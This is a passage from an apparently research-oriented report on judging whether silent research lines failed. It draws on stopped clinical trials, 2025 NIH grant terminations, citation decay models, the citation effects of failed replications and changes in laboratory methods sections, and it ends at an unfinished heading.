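A reviewer also objected that the main model grouped unchallenged claims with verified ones, even though the project's tests suggested that many unchallenged claims were wrong. This could make work from less prestigious institutions look more reliable simply because fewer people checked it. Leaving out the unchallenged claims changed the ratio for top universities only slightly, to 3.3. Lemaitre and colleagues kept the original model, arguing that prestige affects which claims are followed up, so dropping the unchallenged ones could introduce its own bias. The reviewer saw this as another reason to drop them, and complained that the alternative results appeared only in the supplement. The project had not registered its analysis in advance, so it is harder to know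 how much weight to give any one version.

### Beyond fruit flies

Fly immunity is a small field of about 2,000 papers, with unusually good conditions for checking claims. Its researchers have powerful genetic tools and readily share flies and other materials, and commercial interests are weak. Nearly three-quarters of the claims had some follow-up, so a lack of follow-up stood out more than it would in a field where most correct claims also go untested.

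What a lack of follow-up suggests about a claim can also change over time within a field. Unchallenged claims were less common in papers from 1992 to 2001, when many laboratories were working on similar questions, and became more common as the subject broadened. A claim from the earlier period that nobody followed up is therefore more suspicious than one from the later period. Lemaitre and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other organisms, subjects or more recent work.

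## Why do research lines stop?

A wrong claim may go without follow-up for reasons unrelated to the error. The laboratory may have lost its grant or its best student before anyone doubted the claim. Bench scientists rarely publish their reasons for stopping, but the sponsors of clinical trials often do. ClinicalTrials.gov has a field of up to 160 characters where sponsors can explain why a trial stopped early.

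### The reasons that sponsors give

Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, used a language classifier to sort the explanations for 28,561 trials that had stopped by November 2021. Poor enrolment was a stated reason for stopping 36.7% of these trials. A negative outcome, meaning that the treatment didn't seem to work or the trial was unlikely to show that it did, was a stated reason for only 7.6%, and safety or side effects for 3.4%.

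The paper's discussion gives a combined share of 12.7% for efficacy and safety, but the paper's own counts for the two categories add up to only about 11%. Some trials had more than one reason listed, but any overlap between the two categories would make the combined share smaller than 11%. The two categories contain 3,174 trials, which is 12.7% of about 25,000, so the 12.7% may be based on a smaller total number of trials. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

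On 1,675 trials outside its original training set, the classifier's F-score ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, depending on whose labels it was compared with. (The F-score combines precision and sensitivity, with 1 being perfect.) The human annotators also disagreed with one another. Three pairs had kappa scores of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.66, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore come from explanations that people also sort inconsistently. In earlier tests, the classifier did much better on poor enrolment, the largest category, than on most other reasons, so that category is probably also one of the most reliable.

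Two smaller studies sorted the explanations by hand. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) found that 193 of 905 trials (21%) had ended because of their own data and 350 (39%) because of slow enrolment. The 21% figure is probably too high for trials in general, because the sample included only trials with results in the register, and a trial that stops before collecting data has little to post. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) examined 367 trials at German and Californian university hospitals and found that 48% had ended because of low enrolment and 13% because of evidence of futility or harm.

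Poor enrolment has no counterpart in most bench work, which doesn't depend on recruiting volunteers. If the trials that stopped for this reason were excluded, negative outcomes and safety would account for about 18% of the stops in the largest sample, and futility and harm for about 25% in the German and Californian one. These figures are probably better starting points for estimating how often a laboratory stops because of a bad result, though they are still rough.

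A trial that can't find enough patients has also failed in one sense, because it never tested its idea. This is a technical failure under the definitions given earlier for animal experiments. Sponsors' explanations are therefore more useful for judging whether the evidence counted against the treatment than whether the project succeeded.

Trials that stopped early were two to three times as likely as completed trials to have no reported results. In the German sample, 65% of terminated trials had no results reported anywhere, compared with 22% of completed ones. In California, the figures were 28% and 13%.

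Among trials that have already stopped, a lack of publications makes a bad result less likely. Williams and colleagues found journal papers for 46% of the trials that ended because of their own data and 14% of those that ended for other reasons. Of the trials with a known reason for stopping, 24% had ended because of their data, compared with 16% of the unpublished ones. Non-publication has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63 for stopping because of the data, so treating it as a sign of failure would shift an estimate in the wrong direction. This is probably mainly because trials with few patients have little to publish. A laboratory that loses its funding halfway through a project may also have little to publish.

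### Neutral reasons can hide doubt

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also checked whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease it was meant to treat. Drugs with such evidence are more likely to succeed, so the evidence is a rough measure of how good the idea was that doesn't depend on the sponsor's explanation. Trials that stopped for negative outcomes had weaker genetic support than other trials (odds ratio 0.61, where 1 means no difference).

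Trials that stopped for poor enrolment also had weaker genetic support, as did those that stopped for business or administrative reasons. If these reasons were unrelated to the quality of the idea, genetic support should not have differed. A reviewer quoted in Nature Genetics' *Peer Review Information* (2024) had expected these trials to serve as a neutral comparison. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues replied that several factors probably influence a decision to stop and a sponsor may report only one. Doctors may also be slow to refer patients to a trial they have doubts about, in which case poor enrolment would be both the true reason for stopping and a sign of a weak idea.

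Trials that stopped because of COVID-19 are a better neutral comparison, because the pandemic interrupted trials of good and bad ideas alike. Their genetic support did not differ detectably from that of other trials. The same reviewer pointed out that these trials were few and the margin of error was wide, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

Another reviewer, Matt Nelson, objected that the definition of genetic support was so broad that it might mostly show which genes had any known link to disease. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues answered that the typical drug target in their analysis had evidence for only four traits, and that they had matched each target to the disease in the trial. They also shuffled the genetic evidence at random 100 times, and the associations largely disappeared. This makes it unlikely that the associations are purely an artefact, but it doesn't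 show how many stops attributed to poor enrolment concealed doubts about the drug. Diseases that are hard to recruit for may also have little genetic evidence, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody doubted the drug.

### Stopped trials and untested fly claims

Sponsors blamed bad results for about 11% of the trials that stopped early, while 38 of the 45 fly claims that the ReproSci project tested turned out to be wrong. These figures are compatible because they describe different populations. The fly claims came from finished, published work, and the project chose most of them because experts already doubted them.

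The two figures also use different definitions of failure. A trial that stops for lack of patients counts as neutral even if the drug is useless. Similarly, a fly laboratory could publish a false claim and then stop the research because the student who did the work left, without ever learning that the claim was false.

Stopped trials also account for only a small share of clinical failures. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 7.9% of trials stopped early, and told Nature Genetics that a large fraction of the others had unsatisfactory results. Out of 1,000 trials, about 79 would stop early, with efficacy or safety given as the reason for nine or ten of them. If a third (an invented fraction) of the other 921 had disappointing results, the finished trials would include 307 failures. A search of only the stopped trials would then find about 3% of all the failures.

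### When the grant ends

In 2025, the US government ended thousands of research projects in a few months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, terminated 2,291 grants between February and August 2025 and froze another 1,534, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) gives a lower count of 1,392 terminated grants as of 10 April 2026, probably partly because some grants had been reinstated by then.

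Mid-grant terminations used to be extremely rare. According to a Supreme Court dissent cited by the Congressional Research Service, there were fewer than six between 2012 and January 2025. A termination is therefore very unlikely to explain why an NIH-funded project stopped in 2018, but is worth checking for if the project stopped in 2025. Non-renewal has always been common, and is harder to interpret because a funder may decline to renew a grant when the work has gone badly.

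A laboratory may publish less because it lost funding, even though its research succeeded. Sean Eddy's laboratory at Harvard wrote software for comparing DNA and protein sequences that biologists use worldwide. *Some researchers say restored federal funding is too little, too late* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the NIH ended Eddy's grant in 2025 and that he had to let go almost all of his dozen or more staff. He is 60 and doesn't expect to rebuild the laboratory even if the money returns. A future reader may see the group's papers dwindle after 2025, but will be able to tell from other laboratories' methods sections that its software worked.

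The official explanations for these terminations are of little use as evidence of scientific failure. Eddy recalled that the letter described his work as having no value to the US taxpayer. Other researchers received letters with similar language, according to *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*, a study of cancelled grants for doctoral students. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a grant that may have ended because its text mentioned the "diversity" of a type of cell, and the administration had flagged that word. An agent that took the letters literally would record many scientific failures that nobody had observed.

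Dates are much more informative about why projects stopped. The terminated grants covered every region of the country and every type of institution, with 637 at Harvard and 485 at the University of California. By contrast, Grant Witness, which tracks the cancellations, listed no new terminations or reinstatements in its *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026). A scientific failure might end several projects that rely on the same method, but it wouldn't end a cancer study, a sleep study and a training programme at the same university in the same month.

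The effect on the literature will be less sharp. Researchers had already spent about half of the money on the terminated grants, and the projects had produced more than 14,000 publications. Papers also take time to appear, so many of these projects will probably keep producing them for a year or two before stopping, and some will not stop because they have other funding. An agent that looked only at publication dates could easily mistake this gradual decline for loss of interest.

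Changes in how the NIH pays for research could also make active projects look as if they had ended. It used to fund most grants one year at a time, but now pays more of them in full at the start. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that the share of new and competing research project grants paid this way rose from 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025 and was 22% in 2026. The total number of awards fell from about 64,000 to 56,600 over the same period, although the NIH spent its whole grants budget. A project paid in advance needs no further award the next year, so a missing award doesn't mean the work has stopped.

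After a grant is terminated, silence is likely whether or not the approach worked, so it is little evidence of success or failure, and the chance of failure stays close to the base rate. This holds only if the terminations had nothing to do with how well the projects were going. Oliveira and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate the economic loss, and they say that testing it would require data on comparable grants that continued.

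### Deaths, moves and new topics

The death of a leading scientist is easier to date than almost any other reason a research line stops. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. A reader who followed only the collaborators would see the work decline, even though the field as a whole had not lost interest in the subject.

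The newcomers also tended to build on different earlier work, and their papers were more likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while the leader was alive. If so, some approaches that stopped after a death may have lasted as long as they did partly because of the leader's standing. The death explains when the collaborators began publishing less, but the approach they abandoned may still have been unsound.

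Staff departures are rarely the stated reason for stopping a trial. Yerunkar and colleagues found that the principal investigator's departure ended only three of 367 trials (0.8%). Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that stops because the study or key staff had moved were more than twice as common in early phase I trials, which are usually very small. A laboratory project that depends on one postdoctoral researcher is probably more like those small trials than like a large one with several investigators, so 0.8% is likely too low for bench work. If a researcher who left keeps using the method in later papers, at least one person who knew it well still found it useful.

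A change of topic is harder to interpret because a sensible laboratory also changes topic after a failure. Many laboratory heads left fly immunity research after a short time, but nobody recorded why. Trial records give a partial measure of how often research stops for other reasons. Of the 905 trials that Williams and colleagues studied, 51 ended because outside information, such as another trial's results or a change in standard care, had answered the question or made it unimportant.

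The pandemic caused many sudden changes of topic. *Understanding possible differences between haemodialysis and haemodiafiltration* describes a British study of kidney dialysis that began in the summer of 2020. The main hospital had halted clinical research, and the team's staff went to other posts or COVID-19 studies. Kidney studies were in the last group to restart, and the funder then withdrew its money before the team had any useful data. Few teams publish a paper about a study with no results, so most such interruptions probably left only a gap in the record. A gap that begins in the spring of 2020 and affects many unrelated groups is weak evidence against any one group's idea.

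When only one laboratory changes topic, its next papers are better evidence of the reason than the date of the change. If it applies the same method to a new subject, the method probably worked. Failure is more likely if the laboratory keeps studying the subject but drops the method, although a better method may have replaced the old one.

### Company strategy

Companies are much more open than universities about stopping projects for financial reasons. In *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials*, 20 company-funded trials of antibody drugs for children stopped for scientific reasons, 19 for business or strategic reasons and 18 for practical ones. Among trials with other funders, 39 stopped for practical reasons and nine for scientific ones. *Drug development in psoriatic arthritis* attributes 42% of terminations to business decisions, although only about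 45 trials had stopped.

A business decision can depend on the science, since a company has less reason to spend money on a drug its own staff doubt. The weaker genetic support for trials that stopped for business or administrative reasons fits this explanation. Which projects a company drops can suggest why. A company that closes all its work on one disease after a merger has probably changed its strategy, especially if the closed projects used unrelated drugs. If it drops three drugs with the same target but continues its other work on the disease, doubts about the target are a better explanation. Outsiders may not see either pattern, because companies keep much of their early research secret.

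A company's silence about a project can mislead outsiders, as it did with early work on GLP-1, the hormone that later drugs for diabetes and obesity imitate. *Drug Development Failure* (Flier, 2024), written by a participant in that work, reports that a small company and Pfizer had promising early results in people with diabetes. Pfizer ended the project around 1990 because it doubted that patients would accept an injected treatment other than insulin. The first drug of this type reached the American market in 2005, and the class later became one of the most successful in medicine. An outsider in 1995 who inferred from Pfizer's silence that the approach had failed would have been wrong, and would have had no published results from the project to correct the mistake.

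### Lines that start again

Pfizer abandoned its GLP-1 project, but academic groups and other companies continued similar work, so the line as a whole never went dormant.

A revival after a long gap shows that the earlier silence didn't prove the idea false, but the first attempt may still have failed. One reviewer told Nature Genetics that several unsuccessful trials often come before the first successful drug with a particular mechanism. In such cases the idea was right, but the earlier drugs failed for some other reason. If a later team succeeds only after it changes the drug, the dose or the equipment, the first attempt may well have failed for technical reasons. If the original method works unchanged, lack of money or interest better explains the gap.

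Revived research lines are also a biased sample, because people write histories of neglected ideas that eventually succeeded but seldom of those that someone retried and abandoned again.

Court orders may provide a closer approximation to a natural experiment. *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reported that a judge had ordered the NIH to restore funding for some of the terminated grants. The judge ruled on the legality of the terminations and did not assess whether each experiment was working. Researchers could compare restored projects with similar ones that stayed closed, and see how many of the restored ones produce further papers. However, *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* reports that the cuts disrupted more than 380 NIH-funded clinical trials and warns that an interruption can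 damage a trial irreparably. A restored project that publishes nothing further may have lost its patients or staff during the gap, even if its approach was sound.

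## Does a fall in citations show that a finding or technique failed?

Nearly every paper is cited less as it ages, whether or not its claims are right. After a laboratory stops publishing on an approach, other scientists may keep citing its papers for decades or lose interest within a few years. An AI agent could easily detect a decline using citation databases, but the decline can be a sign of failure only if it is steeper than normal. The agent therefore first needs to know how quickly citations to sound papers usually fall.

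### How papers normally age

Citation decay is the fall in a paper's yearly citations as it ages. A quick way to estimate it is to check the age of the references in this year's papers. If half of them are less than seven years old, it might seem that a paper loses half its yearly citations in seven years. In 1970 the librarian Maurice Line pointed out the flaw in this reasoning. Scientists publish more papers every year, so recent work would fill the reference lists even if every paper had the same chance of a citation. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, gives Line's correction:

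corrected half-life = ln(½) / (ln a + ln g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The ageing factor, a, is the number of references to one year's papers divided by the number to the following year's papers. The growth factor, g, is the number of papers published in one year divided by the number published the year before. If the apparent half-life is seven years, a is 0.906. If the literature also grows by 5% a year, g is 1.05 and the corrected half-life is almost 14 years.

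Traag considers the formula a gross oversimplification, but it shows how large the error can be. An agent that assumed yearly citations normally halve every seven years would expect a paper to keep 37% of them after a decade, when about 60% would be typical. A failed technique that kept 45% would then seem to be losing citations more slowly than average.

The normal rate at which citations fall also varies. Traag describes work by Parolo and colleagues, who found that recent papers lose attention faster than older ones did, but that the difference disappears when time is measured in papers published rather than years. References to methods also tend to be older than other references. It is therefore fairest to compare a technique with others from the same field and period.

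A half-life can't describe the early years, when a paper's citations usually rise before they fall. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, derived a curve that covers both phases. They assumed that a paper's chance of a new citation depends on how much the research community values it, how many citations it already has, and its age. The total number of citations after t years is then

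c(t) = m × (exp[λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1)

The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30. Exp is the exponential function, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The other three values differ from paper to paper. Fitness (λ) sets the final citation total, m × (exp[λ] − 1). Immediacy (μ) sets how soon the citations arrive, and longevity (σ) sets how widely they spread over time.

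For example, a paper with λ = 1, μ = 1.61 and σ = 1 would have 19 citations after five years, 34 after ten and 45 after twenty, with a final total of about 52. Its citation rate would fall by more than 60%, from 2.9 a year between years 5 and 10 to 1.1 a year over the next decade, even though nothing was wrong with the paper.

Wang and colleagues fitted the curve to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. For 93.5% of the papers, the actual total 25 years later was within the predicted range. The range extended two standard deviations either side of the forecast, so a range of the right width would contain about 95% of papers. The ranges were therefore realistic, but they may have been too wide to reveal a modest fall in citations.

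Others had less success with the curve. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found very large errors for 14.75% of papers. The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, which standard methods could prevent. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, tested the curve on 4,669 physics papers, using ten years of citations to predict the total after fifty. The average error was about 40% for the 374 papers whose citations built up most slowly. Many of these ended up among the most cited papers in the sample, although their citations had looked ordinary in the first two years.

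The curve also doesn't account for outside events. Wang and colleagues mention older papers on superconductivity, which gained citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. When such a burst ends, citations can drop sharply even if the work is sound.

### Why successful techniques lose citations

A technique can become so familiar that people stop citing its source. Traag calls this "obliteration by incorporation", a term he credits to Garfield, and gives the example of the Nash equilibrium from game theory. The same thing can happen to a laboratory method. Suppose 200 papers a year use a technique and 40% cite the original paper, giving it 80 citations a year. Some years later, 400 papers a year use it but only 15% cite the original. Its annual citations have fallen by 25%, to 60, while its use has doubled.

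Citations to a paper can also fall because scientists cite a review or an improved version of the protocol instead, or buy a kit and name only the manufacturer. In each case the original idea still works. If a better technique replaces the old one, scientists both use and cite the old one less.

The search of methods sections described earlier can separate some of these cases if it also counts mentions of kits and covers several years. Steady use suggests that the technique has become routine, while falling use as a rival spreads suggests that the rival is replacing it. If use falls and nothing takes the technique's place, failure is more plausible, although scientists may only have lost interest in the question they used it to study.

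### What happens after a public failure

The best measurements of how failure affects citations come from replications, mostly in psychology. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate. They modelled how citations to these papers normally changed with age, then compared citations before and after each failure was published. After a failure, the papers averaged 20.82 citations a year, 14% fewer than the 24.09 the model predicted without one.

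Clark and colleagues describe this as the average decline over the 14 years after the original paper appeared, but their model implies that the effect grows, from about 14% immediately to about 35% three years later. Their alternative models give reductions of between 12% and 46% after three years. IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), a think-tank analysis, uses similar figures of about 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years, but describes the evidence as mixed.

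The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Psychologists were becoming more critical of older work generally, so some of these papers might have lost citations even without a failed replication. Studies that compared failed replications with successful ones found smaller declines. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 papers and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was not distinguishable from zero. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little change in citations after 95 replications.

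These null results are weak evidence against a 14% fall. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 100 failed papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop, and both of the smaller samples included successful replications. The two samples also used replications from the same large project, so their results aren't independent.

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, made a more careful comparison in economics. They began with 204 replicated papers and matched as many as they could to papers with nearly identical citation counts in each year before the replication. A negative replication did not detectably reduce a paper's citations over the next three to five years. Replicated papers received more citations than their matches, perhaps because the replication drew attention to them. But the closest matches were mostly papers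 with few citations, so the result may not apply to famous findings.

Unreliable papers can also start out with more citations than reliable ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from psychology, economics, *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate had received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public, though the estimate is consistent with a relative loss of up to three citations a year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

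The pattern may be different in biology. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that, in papers from 2013 to 2020, reproducible models got an average of 3.4 more citations than models that weren't reproducible. The study compares two groups of models and doesn't show what happens to citations when scientists discover a failure. A paper's citation count is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right, and an agent would do better to look for a change in the count.

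Some biomedical evidence suggests that scientists can keep citing contradicted work for years. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, describe earlier research on epidemiological claims that were still cited favourably after randomised trials had contradicted them. They also describe how researchers studying inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, heavily cited the theory that the protein beta amyloid was involved and ignored several studies against it. According to Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, retraction has a much stronger effect, cutting citations to biomedical papers within a year to 45% of those of comparable papers.

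FORRT, a research network that promotes replication, is conducting a larger analysis. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) combines FORRT's library of over 1,000 replications with matched control papers, which should address the main weakness in Clark and colleagues' study. The team presented preliminary results in May 2026, but the abstract gave no figures. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* page lists only the preregistered plan for this analysis.

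### A rough ceiling for silent failures

Anyone can find a published replication, but only the people who ran an experiment, and those they told, know about an unreported failure. If scientists stop citing work because they learn that it failed, an unreported failure should reduce a paper's citations less than a published one. Based on Clark and colleagues' results, the reduction would then be at most roughly 14% at first and perhaps 35% after a few years.

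People who discover a failure also tend to keep it to themselves. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* reports a survey in which researchers commonly said they had lost confidence in their own published findings but rarely made this public. According to IFP, students who can't reproduce a highly cited result often assume they made a mistake and move on. They may continue to cite the paper.

A separate estimate also suggests that silent failures have little effect on citations for most findings. IFP cites a survey in which researchers rated how much their references had influenced them. For a paper with 50 citations, about 9.5% of those citations reflected a major or very major influence. If a silent failure stopped everyone who would have built on the paper from citing it, but nobody who would have mentioned it in passing, citations would fall by only about a tenth.

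The 14% ceiling is less reliable for techniques, because people often cite a technique when they have used it. If a method doesn't work, each laboratory that tries it may discover this, and citations could fall sharply even if nobody publishes the failure. Citations can also fall by more than 14% when the original laboratory stops citing its own work, but that could be because the approach failed or because the grant ended.

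A published failure to replicate can also attract citations that an unreported one doesn't. Clark and colleagues cite estimates that 3% to 12% of citations after a failed replication are critical, and Coupé and Reed's results suggest that a replication brings publicity whatever its outcome. The 14% fall is net of these gains, so supportive citations probably fall by more. If laboratories had already heard that a finding was unreliable, some would also have stopped citing it before the replication was published, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that loss.

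### How long an agent would have to wait

Even a 14% fall is hard to see in one paper. Suppose an agent knows that a sound paper of a certain age and type receives 20 citations a year on average. The actual number will vary by chance, and in the simplest model, the Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 4.5 citations. A 14% fall removes only 2.8.

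The missing citations add up faster than the noise. After ten years the agent would expect 200 citations and find about 172. The gap of 28 is almost exactly two standard deviations, since the square root of 200 is 14.1. In general, the number of expected citations needed for a gap of two standard deviations is

4 / f²

where f is the size of the fall as a fraction. A 14% fall needs about 204 expected citations after the failure. A fall of 35% needs 33, which this paper would reach in under two years, while a fall of 7% needs 816, or about 41 years.

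Most papers get too few citations for a 14% fall to ever stand out. IFP reports that the median paper in biology or medicine receives about 50 in its first 15 years. Even in a well-cited paper, the fall takes longer to detect because citations normally decline with age. If the expected number starts at 20 a year and declines with a half-life of 14 years, the agent needs about 14 years instead of ten.

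Real citation counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts. In Clark and colleagues' main model, the remaining scatter around the fitted curve was 0.43 on a logarithmic scale, which means that one year's citations were typically above or below the curve by a factor of about 1.5. With that much noise, detecting a 14% fall would take more than 30 years, even if each year's error were independent of the last. Errors in the expected curve are worse, because waiting doesn't remove them. If the curve is 14% too high, a sound paper will appear to have failed.

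Suppose the agent does know the curve exactly and the noise is only Poisson. After ten years, a rule that flags any paper at least two standard deviations below expectation would catch about half of the failures that reduced citations by 14%, and would wrongly flag about 2% of sound papers. The likelihood ratio would be about 22, which is strong evidence of failure. But if 30% of sound papers had lost just as many citations because their techniques had become routine or been replaced, the rule would flag about 17% of sound papers and the ratio would drop to 3.

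Combining papers' citation counts reduces the noise. If ten papers depend on the same technique and each is expected to get 20 citations a year, the expected total is 200, and a 14% fall in that total could be distinguishable from noise after one year. This might help an agent that suspects a problem with a widely used technique, but it doesn't explain the fall, because a better technique could draw citations away from all ten papers at once.

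### What the wording of citations adds

Reading the citing papers can reveal a change that doesn't show in the total number of citations. Suppose an agent expects 50 citations to a technique over some period, five from papers that use it and the rest from papers that only mention it. If all five users give up, the total drops to 45, which is well within normal variation. But a drop from five uses to none would happen by chance only 0.7% of the time. Even if the agent mistook 5% of the mentions for use, a drop of this size would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. The agent would still have to find out why people stopped using the technique, but the papers may help, for example if their authors explain why they chose another method.

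A lack of explicit criticism is weak evidence that a technique works, because citing papers rarely mention failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that after a failed replication was published, only 12% of new citations to the original paper acknowledged the failure. At that rate, an agent that read 20 citations would have about an 8% chance of finding no acknowledgement. Unreported failures have no published replication to mention, so the rate must be lower. If it were 1% (an invented figure), an agent that read 100 citations would still have a 37% chance of finding no warning.

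Hardwicke and colleagues examined the wording of citations in four psychology cases where very large replications had strongly contradicted the original finding. One researcher classed each citation as favourable, equivocal, unfavourable or unclassifiable, and a second checked the decision. They changed only 5% of the classifications after discussion, but this doesn't measure independent agreement because the second researcher could see the first one's answer. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited the original did not mention the replication. Of those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half gave a reason for defending it. The rest gave none, so their favourable wording is weak evidence of whether the finding survived.

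Software can do some of this reading, but early tools were not very accurate. *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* (2023) tested a classifier that used the text of replication studies to distinguish failures from successes. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about two-thirds of the time (a score of 0.664), compared with half for guessing. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler explain in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that FORRT now uses language models to identify replications and extract a quotation that states the outcome. Two people check every entry. Identifying replications and their outcomes is easier than finding a silent failure, because researchers who publish a replication usually state the result.

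Many citations may not reflect a fresh reading of the original paper. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) found that scholars describe a paper less accurately when they also cite a later paper that cites it, and that their descriptions tend to be less accurate when the later paper's description is. In one of its examples, citations misreported which patients an earlier study had covered, and so helped spread the belief that opioids carried a low risk of addiction. Ten papers that praise a technique in similar words may have taken their description from one review, in which case an agent should not count them as ten independent reports that it works.

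## What does a quietly changed protocol show?

Papers that cite a technique often copy what others have written about it, but a laboratory's own methods sections describe what its members did at the bench. An AI agent can compare these sections across successive papers to look for method drift, meaning changes in the laboratory's protocol, often without a stated reason. A team that finds a fault in its protocol will probably change it and may never say why, but teams also change protocols that work.

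### Finding the changes

The agent begins by collecting the laboratory's papers and putting them in the order the work was done. Publication dates are only a rough guide to this, since one paper may spend two years in review while another appears within months. Submission and preprint dates are usually closer.

Next, the agent extracts the same details from each paper, including the reagents and their suppliers, the organism or cell line, the doses and times, the controls and the statistical analysis. These details can be scattered across a paper. *ProSearch* (2026), a test of how well software retrieves protocols, collects paragraphs from under dozens of headings, including "materials and methods", "cell lines" and "antibodies". Many papers also put part of their methods in supplementary files. An agent that skipped those files could conclude that a laboratory had dropped a step when it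 had only moved the description there.

The agent then has to match equivalent terms before it can list the differences between each paper and the next. A dose of 0.5 milligrams is the same as one of 500 micrograms, and a supplier may have a new name because another company bought it.

The list also needs a category for details that a paper omits. If one paper names a supplier and the next doesn't, the laboratory may have changed nothing. Palmer reported in *The Scientist* in 2013 that almost half of nearly 240 papers didn't identify all the resources another laboratory would need. If that rate still held and omissions occurred independently, only about a quarter of pairs of papers would allow a full comparison.

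### Following "as previously described"

Many papers replace part of the protocol with a citation to an earlier paper, called a shortcut citation. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* (Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues, 2024) found at least one probable or possible shortcut citation in 90% of 431 biology papers. The agent has to follow each citation back, for example from a 2022 paper to one from 2016 and then to one from 2009, until it finds a full description or reaches a dead end.

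Standvoss and colleagues followed the shortcut citations in 15 papers. Many led to more information, but often only after several steps. Others had the wrong author or year, led to a dead web link, or pointed to a whole textbook without a page number. Some cited papers didn't describe the method, or gave no more detail than the paper that cited them. Fifteen papers are too few to estimate how often shortcut citations fail to lead to the method, and the reviewers knew the fields they were working in.

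Even if the agent finds a complete protocol from 2009, the laboratory may have changed several steps by 2022. Across the three fields that Standvoss and colleagues studied, the typical shortcut citation in a paper was six to eleven years old. Only 10% to 21% of journals asked authors to report changes to methods they had described before, so the phrase "as previously described" is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

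A large project planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments, but Standvoss and colleagues report that none of the original papers contained enough detail to design a replication. When the project asked the original authors for help, 41% were very or extremely helpful, but 32% were unhelpful or didn't reply. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that the project completed only 50 of the 193 experiments, and that poor documentation was one of several reasons.

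Language models can do some of the sorting. *Intern-Atlas* (2026) uses them to map how methods develop from one another. In the first stage, a model reads a paper's introduction and methods, along with the titles and abstracts of its references, and marks every citation that might describe a methodological link. A second stage removes the mistakes. This could help an agent choose which citations to follow, but it would still have to open the cited papers, because an abstract rarely shows whether the full text contains a usable protocol.

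### Reading errors that look like changes

Models now extract some experimental details almost perfectly. In one set of results from *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), an agent correctly identified the cell line and the type of test in all 292 cases. It did slightly worse at identifying how long cells were exposed to a drug in potency tests, with 96% precision and 95% sensitivity.

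The details that matter most for method drift can be among the harder ones to extract. *From archive to resource* (2026) tested how well a model extracted ten kinds of detail from 202 old studies at the drug company Roche. The model made no mistakes on the name and location of the test facility, which usually appeared on the cover page or in their own section. It made errors on the animals' supplier, probably because reports referred to suppliers in different ways, and on the instrument used to analyse blood. It sometimes confused the instrument with its software, or named a real instrument that the study hadn't used.

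Even a small rate of reading errors produces many false changes. Suppose an agent reads each detail correctly 96% of the time and compares 30 details across ten papers. That makes 270 comparisons between consecutive papers, and about 21 of them (8%) will include at least one misread detail. Most of those will look like changes. If the laboratory really changed only ten things, false changes will outnumber real ones by about two to one.

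Running the extraction several times removes some of these errors. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran each model five times on the same articles and counted how often at least three of the five runs gave the correct value. Repetition helps when a model makes different mistakes each time, but an ambiguous sentence about a supplier may mislead it on every run. Having the agent reread the original passages behind every apparent change would be safer, and it is little work when there are only about 30.

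### A replaced antibody

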